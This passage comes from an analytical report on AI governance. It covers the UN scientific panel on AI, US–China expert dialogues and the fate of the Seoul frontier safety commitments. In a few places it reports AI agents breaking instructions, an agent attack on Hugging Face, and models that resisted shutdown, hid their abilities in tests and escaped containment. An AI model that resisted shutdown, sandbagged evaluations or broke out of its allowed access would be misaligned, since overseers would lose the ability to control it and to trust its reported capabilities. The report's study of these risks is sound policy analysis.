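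The members serve in a personal capacity and promise not to take instructions from any government. At their first meeting, in March 2026, they elected Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs. They then had three months to write a preliminary report for the Global Dialogue in July. A comprehensive report is due in 2027.

The preliminary report covers seven areas, which Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) lists:

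- AI science, advances and trajectories;
- uses in science, health, education and agriculture;
- economic implications;
- security, systems and the environment;
- human rights, information and democracy;
- culture, individual autonomy and child safety;
- management, governance and reliability.

| | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Countries at the Bletchley summit, 2023 | UN General Assembly, 2025 |
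| Led by | Bengio | Bengio and Ressa |
| Subject | Emerging risks from the most capable general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, except military uses |
| What governments do | Nominate advisers, who comment on drafts | Appoint the members, but do not approve the text |
| Latest work | Second edition, February 2026 | Preliminary report, July 2026; brief on loss of control, September 2026 |

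### What the UN panel found about frontier systems

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found that very few organisations can build frontier AI systems. American institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13. Governments know much less about the models than the companies that build them do, because the companies design most of the safety tests and largely decide which results officials see. The panel concluded that without independent testing of the kind used for medicines and aircraft, assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill".

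The panel considered AI agents a "step change" for governance. It cites a study which found that the length of software tasks agents can complete was doubling every four to seven months. The panel found no scientific guarantee that agents will follow instructions, and growing evidence that some already break them. It also found that adding a human reviewer does not automatically improve the outcome, and that nobody has yet turned human oversight into a measurable requirement. Governments have promised human control of AI in several declarations, but a ministry cannot check whether a company has kept such a promise until someone defines when a person must be able to step in and what that person must be able to reverse.

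The members were more cautious about biological and chemical weapons. They wrote that AI was gradually reducing the expertise an attacker needs, but that the extent of the danger was still poorly understood. Their mandate also excludes the military side of the subject.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI can issue short briefs between annual reports. It published its first, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), on 21 September, about ten weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The summary lists three conditions for losing control: a goal the developer did not intend, the ability to pursue it, and surroundings that allow it. Bengio said all three had come together in a real system. The panel kept its findings about the attack separate from its discussion of more capable agents, and did not predict a severe loss of control.

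The two bodies define loss of control differently. In February, Bengio and colleagues used the term for systems operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". The UN panel used it for a situation in which people cannot *reliably* direct, constrain or stop a system. OpenAI stopped its agents, so the July attack does not meet the February definition, but it arguably meets the panel's. Ministers who disagree about whether loss of control has happened could therefore each cite one of the two bodies.

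### Findings without recommendations

The General Assembly told the UN panel to be relevant to policy without prescribing it. The International AI Safety Report also makes no specific policy recommendations. Before the UN panel began work, United Nations University (2025) advised such scientific bodies to stay out of policymaking but make their results directly usable for decisions.

The argument for not recommending policies in the reports is that officials who disagree about policy can still agree on facts. A Chinese official and an American one may both accept that some models behave differently when they recognise a test. If the report also called for a licensing system, an official who opposed licensing would have a reason to dispute the finding too.

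This has worked fairly well with China, which nominated an adviser to the International AI Safety Report and voted for the members of the UN panel. Xinhua also quoted Bengio's warning that science cannot guarantee AI will not cause catastrophic harm. It has not worked with the Trump administration, which nominated no adviser for the report's 2026 edition and voted against the UN panel, although neither body could tell the United States what to do.

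The New Delhi summit showed a drawback of the reports' making no recommendations. India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote a foreword to the February edition that drew attention to "dangerous capability thresholds" and to safety commitments that take effect if a model reaches them. Later that month his government hosted the summit, whose declaration contains neither thresholds nor the word "safety". A recommendation would not have bound Vaishnaw, but journalists could have asked why India had rejected it.

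The scientists may also lack the evidence to recommend much. The UN panel counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, from laws to company codes, and found that few of them measure their real-world effect. If it had recommended licensing, it would have had little proof that licensing works for AI. The members have listed the effectiveness of such instruments as a possible subject for a later brief. That brief could be more useful to a minister than a recommendation, because it could show which rules had worked elsewhere and at what cost.

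The panel sometimes goes beyond describing the evidence and evaluates policy. Its members wrote that legal incentives "are needed" to make companies develop safer systems, and they called a UN-based platform for talks between governments, scientists and developers "one promising option". A government that suspects the UN of seeking power over AI will notice that a UN panel saw promise in a larger role for the UN.

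### Should governments approve the text?

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gives governments more control over its conclusions. They approve its summaries for policymakers line by line, which makes it hard for a government to disown a sentence later but also lets a reluctant government hold out for weaker wording. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, makes the comparison in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. He reports that approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicised.

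The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed a compromise in which an advisory council would review the UN report and could add notes, but the scientists' text would stay unchanged. The UN panel has no such step, and its findings are "not subject to UN review or approval". This seems the better choice for frontier AI. APEC leaders struggled to agree on what to call the technology, and a sentence about deceptive models could be out of date before a similar negotiation over it ended. The disadvantage is that no government has endorsed any finding in either report.

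### Has the UN panel shown that it is independent?

A week after the preliminary report came out, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden argued that the panel had not established its independence and that readers had to take it on trust (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026, *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*). They said they had no evidence that anyone had captured the panel.

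The panel names its donors as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund whose money comes from the technology industry, but it does not say how much each gave or on what conditions. The report also includes no declarations of members' interests. These omissions matter because, by Oweke's count, four of the 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology companies.

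Tucker and colleagues also objected that the panel had played down disagreement, which its mandate required it to document. The members stated a "broad consensus" and added that none of them had to endorse every point. This criticism is only partly fair. The panel did report conflicting evidence, such as falling employment among young workers in some American occupations and almost no effect in Denmark. It also listed subjects on which it could not draw confident conclusions. But it did not say where its own members disagreed, or how they settled the wording when they did.

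The critics noted that the panel used developers' evidence even though it had warned against relying on developers' tests. For example, its account of the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model cites Anthropic's own publications. The panel had few alternatives, since Anthropic had restricted the model and outsiders could not freely test it, but the panel could have marked which claims no outsider had checked.

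The critics' claim that the report puts frontier AI and catastrophic risk ahead of existing harms is weaker, because the panel devoted long passages to children's safety, discrimination, false information and the languages that AI handles poorly. They are more persuasive when they say the panel should explain how it chose and ranked its subjects.

The critics proposed published declarations of interest, a standing committee on conflicts of interest and pooled funding that no single donor could tie to a particular result. They also wanted the scientists firmly separated from their secretariat, which the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies coordinates. Oweke reports that member states had not wanted to entrust the secretariat to that office and had preferred to draw on several UN bodies. The critics also have relevant connections. Virginia Dignum served on the UN advisory body that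 recommended creating the panel, and Tech Policy Press, which published the article, has received money from the Omidyar Network.

The panel does not appear to have replied directly, but its existing rules address some of the points. Members must disclose potential conflicts of interest, and the secretariat does not direct the scientific work. UN University staff who helped with the drafting answered to the panel on content. These rules protect against interference by the UN better than against influence from industry, because the public cannot see what members disclosed. Oweke adds that the founding resolution let the panel write its own rules of procedure, so it could adopt most of the proposed remedies without asking governments.

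### Two reports with some of the same people

Bengio leads both the UN panel and the International AI Safety Report, and at least three other people have worked on both. Panel members Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir were senior advisers to the International AI Safety Report, and Balaraman Ravindran, also on the panel, is among that report's named contributors. Mila says that several members of its community also contributed to the UN report.

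The overlap has helped the two bodies divide the work. Bengio and colleagues dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects from the 2026 edition, partly to complement the UN panel's broader assessment.

But it also makes agreement between the reports weak confirmation. The UN panel cites the International AI Safety Report for several important points, including the "evidence dilemma", in which officials who wait for proof of a danger may act too late. Bengio and colleagues give equal weight to the opposite mistake of acting too early and entrenching measures that do not work. Bengio's name is also on IDAIS statements and the Global Call for AI Red Lines, so a government that wanted to dismiss all of these texts could start by attacking him.

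Some UN panel members have a different emphasis. On the day of the September brief, Joëlle Barral, a member who works at Google DeepMind, was asked about a former Anthropic employee's claim that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. She said that "investing in fear is not that helpful" (The Straits Times, *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks*). Ressa also criticised a debate in which AI is either about to end the world or does not matter. Bengio agreed that scientists should separate what they know from what they can only plausibly infer.

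### Citation and effect

Officials have used the reports. A British minister and Vaishnaw wrote forewords to the February edition, and Australia's industry department published a page on it. The UN panel's co-chairs have briefed the General Assembly, and António Guterres endorsed the September brief within hours. These examples show that officials know about the reports and find it helpful to mention them.

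An effect on policy is harder to establish, because it requires evidence that a government acted differently because of a finding. On the day the September brief appeared, 22 countries declared that AI "must remain under human direction, insight and control", according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. The brief probably did not cause the declaration, since diplomats usually agree on such texts in advance. Both were more likely responses to the July attack. Similarly, California passed SB 53, a law on frontier developers, eight months after the first International AI Safety Report, but the timing alone does not show that the report influenced the law.

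The Global Dialogue is a better test because delegates heard the UN panel's findings before the co-chairs wrote their summary. The summary still did not list frontier safety as an area of agreement. The findings may have influenced individual delegations, but they did not lead to a consensus on frontier safety in two days.

The evidence that the reports influence policy would be stronger if a ministry cited a specific finding when it changed a budget, a test or a rule. For example, a government that accepted the panel's conclusion that officials see mainly what developers choose to share could require access to unreleased models and hire people able to test them. Its explanation to parliament would show whether the report had prompted these changes.

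## Have expert dialogues changed what governments say and do?

Experts in the dialogues have probably influenced how China participates in international talks on AI safety. There is much less evidence that they have changed what the Chinese government requires of its developers or set the agenda for its talks with the United States. Most claims of success come from people who organise or attend the dialogues, which is a good reason to check them.

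### Four tests

Suppose scientists at a closed meeting in March propose that AI companies tell the government within 24 hours if an agent escapes from a test. In September a ministry adopts a 24-hour rule. Four tests help to judge whether the scientists had anything to do with it:

- *timing*: the experts made their proposal before the officials adopted theirs;
- *match*: the official text follows the proposal closely, even in details that officials could easily have written differently;
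- *carrier*: a known person or document took the proposal to the officials;
- *alternatives*: the officials would probably not have done the same thing anyway.

Timing is the easiest to check and proves the least. A match can prove a lot or almost nothing, depending on how unusual the wording is. Imagine an observer who starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that the scientists influenced the ministry. If the ministry had merely promised that AI would be "safe and controllable", she should hardly change her mind, because ministries often write such things. Say the chance of that promise is 90% with the scientists' influence and 80% without it. Her estimate rises only to 22%. But if the chance of a 24-hour rule is 50% with their influence and 5% without it, her estimate rises to 71%:

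(0.2 × 0.5) ÷ (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.05) ≈ 0.71

If the country's cybersecurity law already gave companies 24 hours to report a break-in, the 5% figure is far too low and the match is only weak evidence.

The carrier test is somewhat unfair to closed meetings. Guest and colleagues expected much of a dialogue's influence to come from participants talking privately to their own organisations, which leaves no public trace. So a missing carrier does not show that a dialogue failed, though organisers cannot treat it as evidence of success either.

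### How China got its safety association

The China AI Safety and Development Association debuted in February 2025 at an event alongside the Paris summit. Singer and colleagues traced its origins using dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language documents.

A small group of Chinese scientists had worried about catastrophic risks from AI since the late 2010s. They began to want a Chinese AI safety institute after Britain and the United States announced theirs at Bletchley. At a Beijing conference in June 2024, several Chinese panellists, responding to the American physicist Max Tegmark, were enthusiastic about the idea. A month later the Communist Party's leaders set a goal of creating a system to supervise AI safety. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then competed to become the national institute, and websites appeared claiming to represent it.

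The government avoided choosing between them. The association is a network of existing institutions, including Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and research groups under the industry ministry. It easily meets the carrier test, because four of its main figures have each signed at least one IDAIS statement: Andrew Yao, the policy scholar Xue Lan, the AI researcher Zeng Yi and the former diplomat Fu Ying. Institutes led by Xue and Yao hosted the launch.

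Timing and match are less straightforward. The idea of a national institute came from the British and American governments, not from a dialogue. The association's aims are closer to IDAIS. In their launch document, the founders asked for scientific consensus on "risks and red lines" and for "early warning thresholds" for systems that might pose catastrophic or existential risks. IDAIS scientists had proposed red lines in Beijing in March 2024 and early-warning thresholds in Venice that September. (The Chinese version of the launch document asks for early warning of such systems but does not mention thresholds.)

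This match is weak evidence that the experts influenced the government, because some of the same people were behind both sets of proposals and were repeating their own ideas under a new name. The government's contribution was to let these particular experts speak for China, and any account of their influence needs to explain why it did so.

China might well have set up a similar body without the expert dialogues. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* points out that China had promised as early as 2017 to take an active part in global AI governance. Ten jurisdictions had also launched institutes by the Paris summit. Singer and colleagues think the government backed the association mainly because it wanted a global role.

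The association's focus is harder to explain as a way for China to gain a place in international discussions. When France and India announced their own institutes in January 2025, neither mentioned that advanced AI might be difficult to control. A month later, China's association made catastrophic risk its main concern. A government that wanted only a place in the discussions could have copied India, so the experts probably influenced what China's representatives talk about.

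Expert dialogues have made much less difference at home. Britain's institute started with £50 million a year and now has more than 100 staff. The Chinese association had no dedicated staff or budget when Singer and colleagues studied it, and its website was only in English. Its name puts "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese. Later in 2025, the same researchers wrote in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, published by AI Frontiers, that the association had taken little substantive action on risks that could affect the whole world.

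Singer convenes talks between American and Chinese AI experts, according to his Carnegie Endowment biography, and Oliver Guest co-wrote the advice to dialogue organisers. Both have a stake in such dialogues, so their doubts about the association are more persuasive than their praise.

### China's wording on loss of control

By August 2024 a Carnegie Endowment analyst saw growing evidence that Chinese scientists and policymakers shared Western concerns about extreme risks. Chinese official statements have become more specific since then. Most of the passages below come from Singer and colleagues or from MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). MIRI, an American research institute, collected its quotations to show that China is willing to cooperate, so its selection favours that view.

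| Date | Chinese source | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Ethical norms from the science ministry | AI should be "always under human control" |
| July 2023 | Ambassador to the UN | People must be able to "press the stop button" |
| July 2024 | Communist Party's Third Plenum | "AI safety supervision and regulation system" |
| April 2025 | Politburo study session | "unprecedented risks and challenges" |
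| July 2026 | Xi Jinping, in Shanghai | Measures to "forestall loss of control" |
| September 2026 | TC260, the main standards committee for AI and cybersecurity | "recursive self-improvement", deception and disobedience as risks |

The basic demand for human control predates the first IDAIS meeting in October 2023, so IDAIS cannot explain it. Chinese experts may still have contributed to it. Xue Lan chaired the body that published the 2021 norms, and Fu Ying had led work in 2019 on a set of principles, one of which was that AI should be safe and controllable. IDAIS therefore brought together people who already had some influence in Beijing, so it is hard to say how much the meetings added.

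The party's July 2024 goal is too vague to match with anything. Party leaders mentioned it alongside public safety problems such as pandemics, but the official explanation referred to jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations.

The Politburo's language in April 2025 looks like more promising evidence of influence, though it could also have come from China's existing emergency planning. Its members wanted systems for "technical monitoring, risk warning, and emergency response", seven months after the Venice scientists had asked for emergency preparedness. Singer and colleagues thought the association's leaders might be influencing the country's leadership. But Chinese officials also use this language for floods and epidemics, and China's 2007 emergency response law already had one chapter on monitoring and warning and another on emergency response. Officials who had decided to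 treat AI as a public danger would have used those words even if the Venice scientists had said nothing.

The clearest change is in the work of TC260. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) provides a baseline, because it uses documents collected in April 2024, a month after the Beijing dialogue and too soon for it to have had much effect. The paper found some Chinese concern about models that copy themselves or evade control, but far less than in American documents. TC260 mentioned chemical and biological weapons in one version of a safety standard that year but dropped the reference from a later draft.

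Two years later the same committee warned that AI might develop faster than people could anticipate or control. It treated deception and disobedience as risks of the models themselves. These warnings are close to the earlier Beijing red lines on self-improvement and deception. But the committee also discussed industry reports of models that resisted shutdown, hid their abilities in tests and escaped containment, and those reports are probably the more direct source. By September 2026, two months after the attack on Hugging Face, the committee would probably have known that an AI agent might escape even without the scientists' 2024 statement.

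Ya-Qin Zhang, one of the four IDAIS conveners, has claimed that governments, including China's, used the group's statements. He is well placed to know, since the scientists presented their Beijing proposals to senior Chinese officials, but he also has an obvious interest in the group appearing influential. "Used" could mean that an official read a statement, quoted it to a minister or copied part of it into a standard. Only copying it into a standard would change what a developer has to do, and it would leave a text that others could compare with the original. None of the passages in the table mentions IDAIS. Zhang's claim makes it more likely that the statements reached Chinese officials, but it does not show that they changed a policy.

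ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, similarly states in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) that expert dialogues "have informed" official negotiations. Its source is the paper by Siddiqui and colleagues, who wrote that such diplomacy had advanced official efforts but gave no example of an official using a statement. Siddiqui works for the Safe AI Forum, which runs IDAIS, so the UN agency's claim traces back to the organisers.

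### The agenda for the US–China talks

Siddiqui and colleagues looked for subjects that the Chinese and American governments could usefully discuss. They sorted 430 passages from 30 Chinese and 14 American documents by the risk or policy each passage concerned, and graded how far the two countries agreed. Agreement was strong on the need for transparent and reliable systems, moderate on dangerous capabilities, and weak on privacy and legal liability. They then recommended different subjects for governments, standards bodies, companies and outside experts.

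Their advice to governments can be compared with what officials announced between September and November 2026.

| Subject | Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025 | Officials, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Compare tests for capabilities that matter to national security | Exchange best practices for testing before release |
| Thresholds | Agree which capabilities are critical | Nothing announced |
| Non-state actors | Keep advanced AI, including stolen model weights, out of their hands | Nothing announced |
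| Incidents | Not among the recommended subjects | A channel for warnings |
| Human control | Not among the recommended subjects | Human judgement "firmly in command" |

Only testing appears in both columns. Even that match is weak evidence of influence, because Siddiqui and colleagues chose their subjects by reading what both governments had already written. Such a list should resemble the governments' later agenda whether or not any official reads it. The paper came out early enough to have influenced that agenda, but there is no known person or channel that brought it to officials.

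Bessent described the incident channel as a way to share information about AI incidents serious enough to affect national security, according to Infostart's *Az AI-biztonságról is egyeztetett Kína és Amerika a csütörtöki Trump–Hszi csúcs előtt* (2026). The Venice scientists had proposed something similar in 2024, when they wanted governments to report incidents to one another. But the events of summer 2026 offer a simpler explanation for the channel. VOA linked it to the attack on Hugging Face and the Australian break-in. If Bessent had read about either, he might well have wanted a way to tell Beijing that a future incident was an accident.

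The two governments had planned to discuss AI before the incidents happened, so the incidents cannot explain everything. In late April 2026, a group of American experts spent six days in Shanghai and Beijing discussing loss of control. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Ahead of Beijing* reports that during their visit the *Wall Street Journal* confirmed AI would be on the agenda when Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May. It also describes a standing effort within the Trump administration to watch for runaway systems and catastrophic misuse. Officials were therefore already concerned, and the summer's incidents probably turned that concern into a specific request. The experts' work may have made the request easier to draft, but no public evidence shows that it did.

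There is better evidence that expert dialogues influenced the statement on nuclear weapons that Biden and Xi made in November 2024. Jack Shanahan, a retired American general who takes part in talks on military AI, told reporters that the statement was "only possible by years of quiet dialogue" on that subject (KPBS, *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI*, 2026). DefenseScoop (2024) reported that he attended a closed meeting with Chinese experts in Thailand in May 2024. An article in Tech Policy Press credits the talks between Brookings and Tsinghua University with laying the groundwork for the official talks in Geneva. Brookings (2026) argues that its dialogue could explore new issues before either government had settled its position.

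The experts had discussed the same promise before the presidents made it, so both the timing and the content fit. The accounts of how the experts' ideas reached the governments are plausible, but they all come from people with a stake in dialogue. The case for the experts' influence is weakest on alternative explanations. The United States had already committed itself to human control of its nuclear weapons in 2022, so the experts could have affected only China's willingness to say the same. Shanahan may be right about that, but Chinese officials would have to confirm it.

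Sarah Beran, formerly the top China official on Biden's National Security Council, gives the most detailed account of how expert dialogues can influence governments. China had cut off talks between the US and Chinese militaries in 2022. "We floated some ideas in Track Two dialogues" about how to resume them, she told KPBS, including how senior the officials should be and which topics they should discuss. Her colleagues then took the ideas into formal negotiations, and Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in 2023 to restart the talks.

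Beran now has a stake too, as the incoming president of a committee that runs such dialogues, but she was in government at the time and describes specific steps. However, her example does not involve AI, and the ideas started with officials. The experts gave those officials a low-risk way to try out an offer, which is useful but different from changing what a government wants.

### Scientists and the missile treaty

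The best-known example of scientists changing what governments wanted is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to build very few defences against each other's missiles. The reasoning is that a country that can block retaliation may be tempted to strike first, and its rival will build more missiles to get through.

Emanuel Adler traced the idea in *The Emergence of Cooperation* (1992), published in the same journal issue in which Haas introduced epistemic communities. American scientists and strategists developed it in the late 1950s and early 1960s. Some advised the Kennedy administration, and some explained the idea to Soviet colleagues at the Pugwash conferences and similar meetings. In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), Matthew Evangelista used Soviet archives and participants' recollections to trace how it reached Moscow.

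The case does well on the first three tests. American scientists argued against missile defences at a Pugwash meeting in 1964. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, was still defending such systems to President Johnson in 1967, but his government signed the treaty in 1972. The idea is also unusual, since few governments would think of leaving their own cities undefended unless they had heard the argument for it. Soviet scientists who held senior posts in the Academy of Sciences and had access to the leadership passed the argument on.

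Even this case has other possible explanations. Missile defences were expensive and did not work well, and once the United States decided to build its own in 1969, the Soviet Union had something to gain from a bargain. The scientists may have supplied the reasoning for a bargain that both sides would have wanted anyway.

Still, this case is stronger than any of those on AI, mainly because the Soviet government reversed its position. China had asked for human control of AI before the first IDAIS meeting, so IDAIS had no comparable resistance to overcome. Historians could also read internal Soviet documents decades later, while similar records of the Politburo's 2025 discussion of AI may never become public.

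Evangelista also found that scientists' influence depended on the type of government. Few Soviet scientists could reach the leaders, but a leader whom they convinced could change policy quickly. American scientists could reach policymakers more easily but had more trouble changing policy, because they also had to win over Congress and several agencies. This difference could favour Chinese participants in today's dialogues. American participants have sometimes struggled to gain access too. The Johnson administration avoided Pugwash for fear that opponents would accuse it of dealing with communist stooges, according to research cited by Guest and colleagues.

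The comparison may also be too hopeful. By 1972 the Soviet Union had roughly caught up with the United States in nuclear weapons. A writer in ChinaTalk thinks the better parallel for AI is China today, which is behind in nuclear weapons and is racing towards parity instead of negotiating limits. If that is right, good arguments from scientists will not be enough until both governments think they are evenly matched.

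Experts influenced policy more quickly in biology. Scientists at the 1975 Asilomar conference proposed safety rules for their own genetic engineering experiments. Guest and colleagues note that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and similar bodies abroad adopted the recommendations. The NIH paid for much of the research, so it could make the rules a condition of its grants. No government has that leverage over frontier AI companies, which largely fund their own work.

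### Could the dialogues do harm?

Expert influence on governments is welcome only if the advice is good. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), describe an AI safety community that sustains itself through web forums, career advice, forecasting and prize competitions as well as research. They argue that its members' claims to knowledge are tied to their moral convictions, including ideas from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. Outsiders should therefore examine those convictions as well as the claims.

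Shared values do not disqualify the group, since Haas made them part of his definition. The overlap between people who appear to confirm one another's views is a more serious problem, and it extends to the research on dialogues. Siddiqui and colleagues thank the Carnegie study's three authors for comments on their draft, so the two works, though careful, are not independent.

Guest and colleagues suggest publishing at least some of the participants' names. They also mention the bolder remedy of letting journalists attend. Paul Berg, the main organiser at Asilomar, did this so that the public would not see "a secretive meeting of scientists" handing down conclusions. Guest and colleagues think confidentiality usually matters more. They are probably right about a discussion of how to defeat a safety filter, but much less so about a proposal to license every frontier model, which would affect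 many people who were not at the meeting.

The risk of leaks is easier to manage. In *Topics for track IIs*, Guest and Williams (2024) distinguish between spreading knowledge of how to build dangerous systems and accidentally revealing what one's own side's systems can do. An engineer who explains that her company's model found a flaw in a power grid's software may reveal what the model can do without helping anyone build one. Employers who fear such leaks can also stop useful people from attending. A rule against sharing technical details helps only if participants respect it, so Guest and colleagues recommend choosing people who will.

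Expert dialogues can also lead participants to want their own country to build powerful AI first, and no confidentiality rule can prevent this. To explain why AI might be catastrophic, an expert has to explain how powerful it could become, and some listeners will decide to pursue that power. Guest and colleagues say they have repeatedly seen people react this way, at least temporarily. They advise organisers to keep military uses off the agenda because these encourage participants to think about winning. But the talks most likely to have influenced a US–China agreement were about military AI, so following this advice everywhere would exclude one of the more productive subjects.

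Governments can also use dialogues as a substitute for action. A state can send distinguished scientists abroad to warn about catastrophe while asking nothing of its own companies. China's association fits this description fairly well so far. Singer and colleagues call the association a "passport" to important conversations, and it earns the government credit for concern about safety while the government gives up almost nothing.

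Supporters can reply that the association did not displace stricter regulation of frontier AI, since the government was not about to introduce any, and that experts now have a platform from which to ask for more. Guest and colleagues add that a joint statement shows each government that experts on the other side are worried too, which weakens the excuse that safety measures would only help a reckless rival. This reply is reasonable for an organisation in its first two years, but it will become less convincing if the association still has no budget after ten.

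Critics also complain that the dialogues neglect people whom AI is already harming. Guest and colleagues chose a narrow focus because participants who tried to cover every harm would deal with each one superficially. They say other dialogues should cover other risks. This is a fair division of labour if those dialogues take place and officials give them equal attention.

The complaint also has a practical side, because a dialogue that discussed only catastrophe would leave out the subjects on which the United States and China already agree most. Siddiqui and colleagues found that American and Chinese documents about risks agreed most strongly on unreliable systems and on users who cannot tell how a system reached its decision. These problems already affect people in both countries, such as those refused a loan. Siddiqui and colleagues recommended that standards bodies take up reliability,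 because companies in both countries increasingly sell their products abroad.

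## Did the companies' summit promises become rules?

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 AI developers promised to publish plans for handling severe risks, and not to build or release a model they could not make safe enough. The promise to publish plans has since become law in California and, in a different form, in the European Union. The promise to hold back unsafe models has fared worse. In February 2026, Anthropic, which had published the first such plan, withdrew its own pledge to pause.

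### What the developers promised in Seoul

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024. AGORA's copy, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), lists the first signatories. Nine were American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, IBM and Inflection AI. The others were Samsung Electronics and Naver from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France and Zhipu AI from China. 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and NVIDIA joined later.

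Each signatory had to publish a *frontier safety framework* by the Paris summit in February 2025. This policy explains which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it does when it finds them. The framework had to set thresholds, with examples, at which a model's risks would be intolerable unless the developer reduced them. It also had to explain how the developer would keep risks below those thresholds and what it would do if a model reached one.

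For instance, a company might set a threshold at a model that can guide a chemistry student through making a nerve agent. If tests suggest that its new model can do this, the company adds filters and tests again. If neither the filters nor anything else works, the strictest promise applies, which is "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

The signatories left themselves a lot of freedom. Each company sets its own thresholds, with advice from its home government "as appropriate", and judges for itself whether a model has crossed one. It may also change its approach as the science develops, as long as it publishes its reasons. That permission covers all eight numbered paragraphs, including the one with the promise not to deploy, so a company can arguably withdraw the promise without breaking the agreement.

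### How many kept their word?

Twelve of the 20 signatories had published a framework by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. IBM summarised its existing practices and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, but METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* does not include either company among the twelve. The six signatories that had published no framework or similar document were Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and all three Chinese companies (01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu AI).

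Some published frameworks omit conditions the companies had promised to include. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine and conditions for halting development in eight. Only six contained both: those of Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. So even before Anthropic changed its position, fewer than a third of the signatories had written the whole of the strictest Seoul promise into their policies.

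Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in older high-risk industries, such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: finding risks, analysing them, reducing them, and deciding who is responsible. A framework gets 0% on a criterion it does not mention and 100% for meeting the highest standard. Firm commitments ("we will") score higher than tentative ones ("we may consider"). Two researchers did the first scoring and two others checked it.

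Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best answer any competitor had given on each criterion would score 54%, so a lack of good examples does not explain many of the low scores.

The companies did especially badly at stating how much risk they would accept, for example as a maximum number of deaths or amount of economic damage. None scored as high as 25% on this subject. Hardly any committed to searching for kinds of danger not already on their lists. On loss of control, most described research they hoped to do instead of safeguards they would use.

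These scores depend heavily on the benchmark, which Stelling and colleagues call aspirational. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) covers a separate set of promises that 16 companies made to the US government, beginning in July 2023. All six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, scored at least 66% in that study. Anthropic and OpenAI are members, so the same companies can look fairly conscientious or quite careless depending on the criteria.

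Rankings vary too. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while the AI Lab Watch project gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta only 5%, because it considered more than the frameworks. Stelling and colleagues also had a possible conflict of interest, because they worked at SaferAI, which had helped write the framework of G42, the company that came third. They disclose this and publish their reasons for every score, so readers can check them.

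A more serious limitation is that companies may do more or less than they promise in their frameworks. xAI had committed to sharing its evaluation results, but it released Grok 4 without a model card, the document that describes a model's tests and limits. It also removed specific capability thresholds from its draft framework before publishing the final version in August 2025, six months after the deadline. Grok 4, released the month before, exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyberattacks.

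### Anthropic withdraws its pledge to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, eight months before the Seoul summit, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic had committed to pausing a model's development if it could not put the required safeguards in place before the model reached the next capability level. The company dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026.

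Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. Its tests often could not show whether a model had passed a threshold. Its biology tests, for example, no longer supported a strong argument that the risk was low, but did not show that it was high either. The political climate had also turned against regulation. And one company alone might be unable to provide some of the safeguards needed for more capable models, such as protection against the most skilled state hackers.

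The argument behind these reasons was that if a careful developer pauses while its competitors continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the best models. An Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

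The company still promises to delay in two situations, which an appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes. Both concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could compress two years of recent AI progress into one:

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risks, or until it loses its lead.
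- There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong case that its own is safe. Anthropic will then delay until it matches their precautions.

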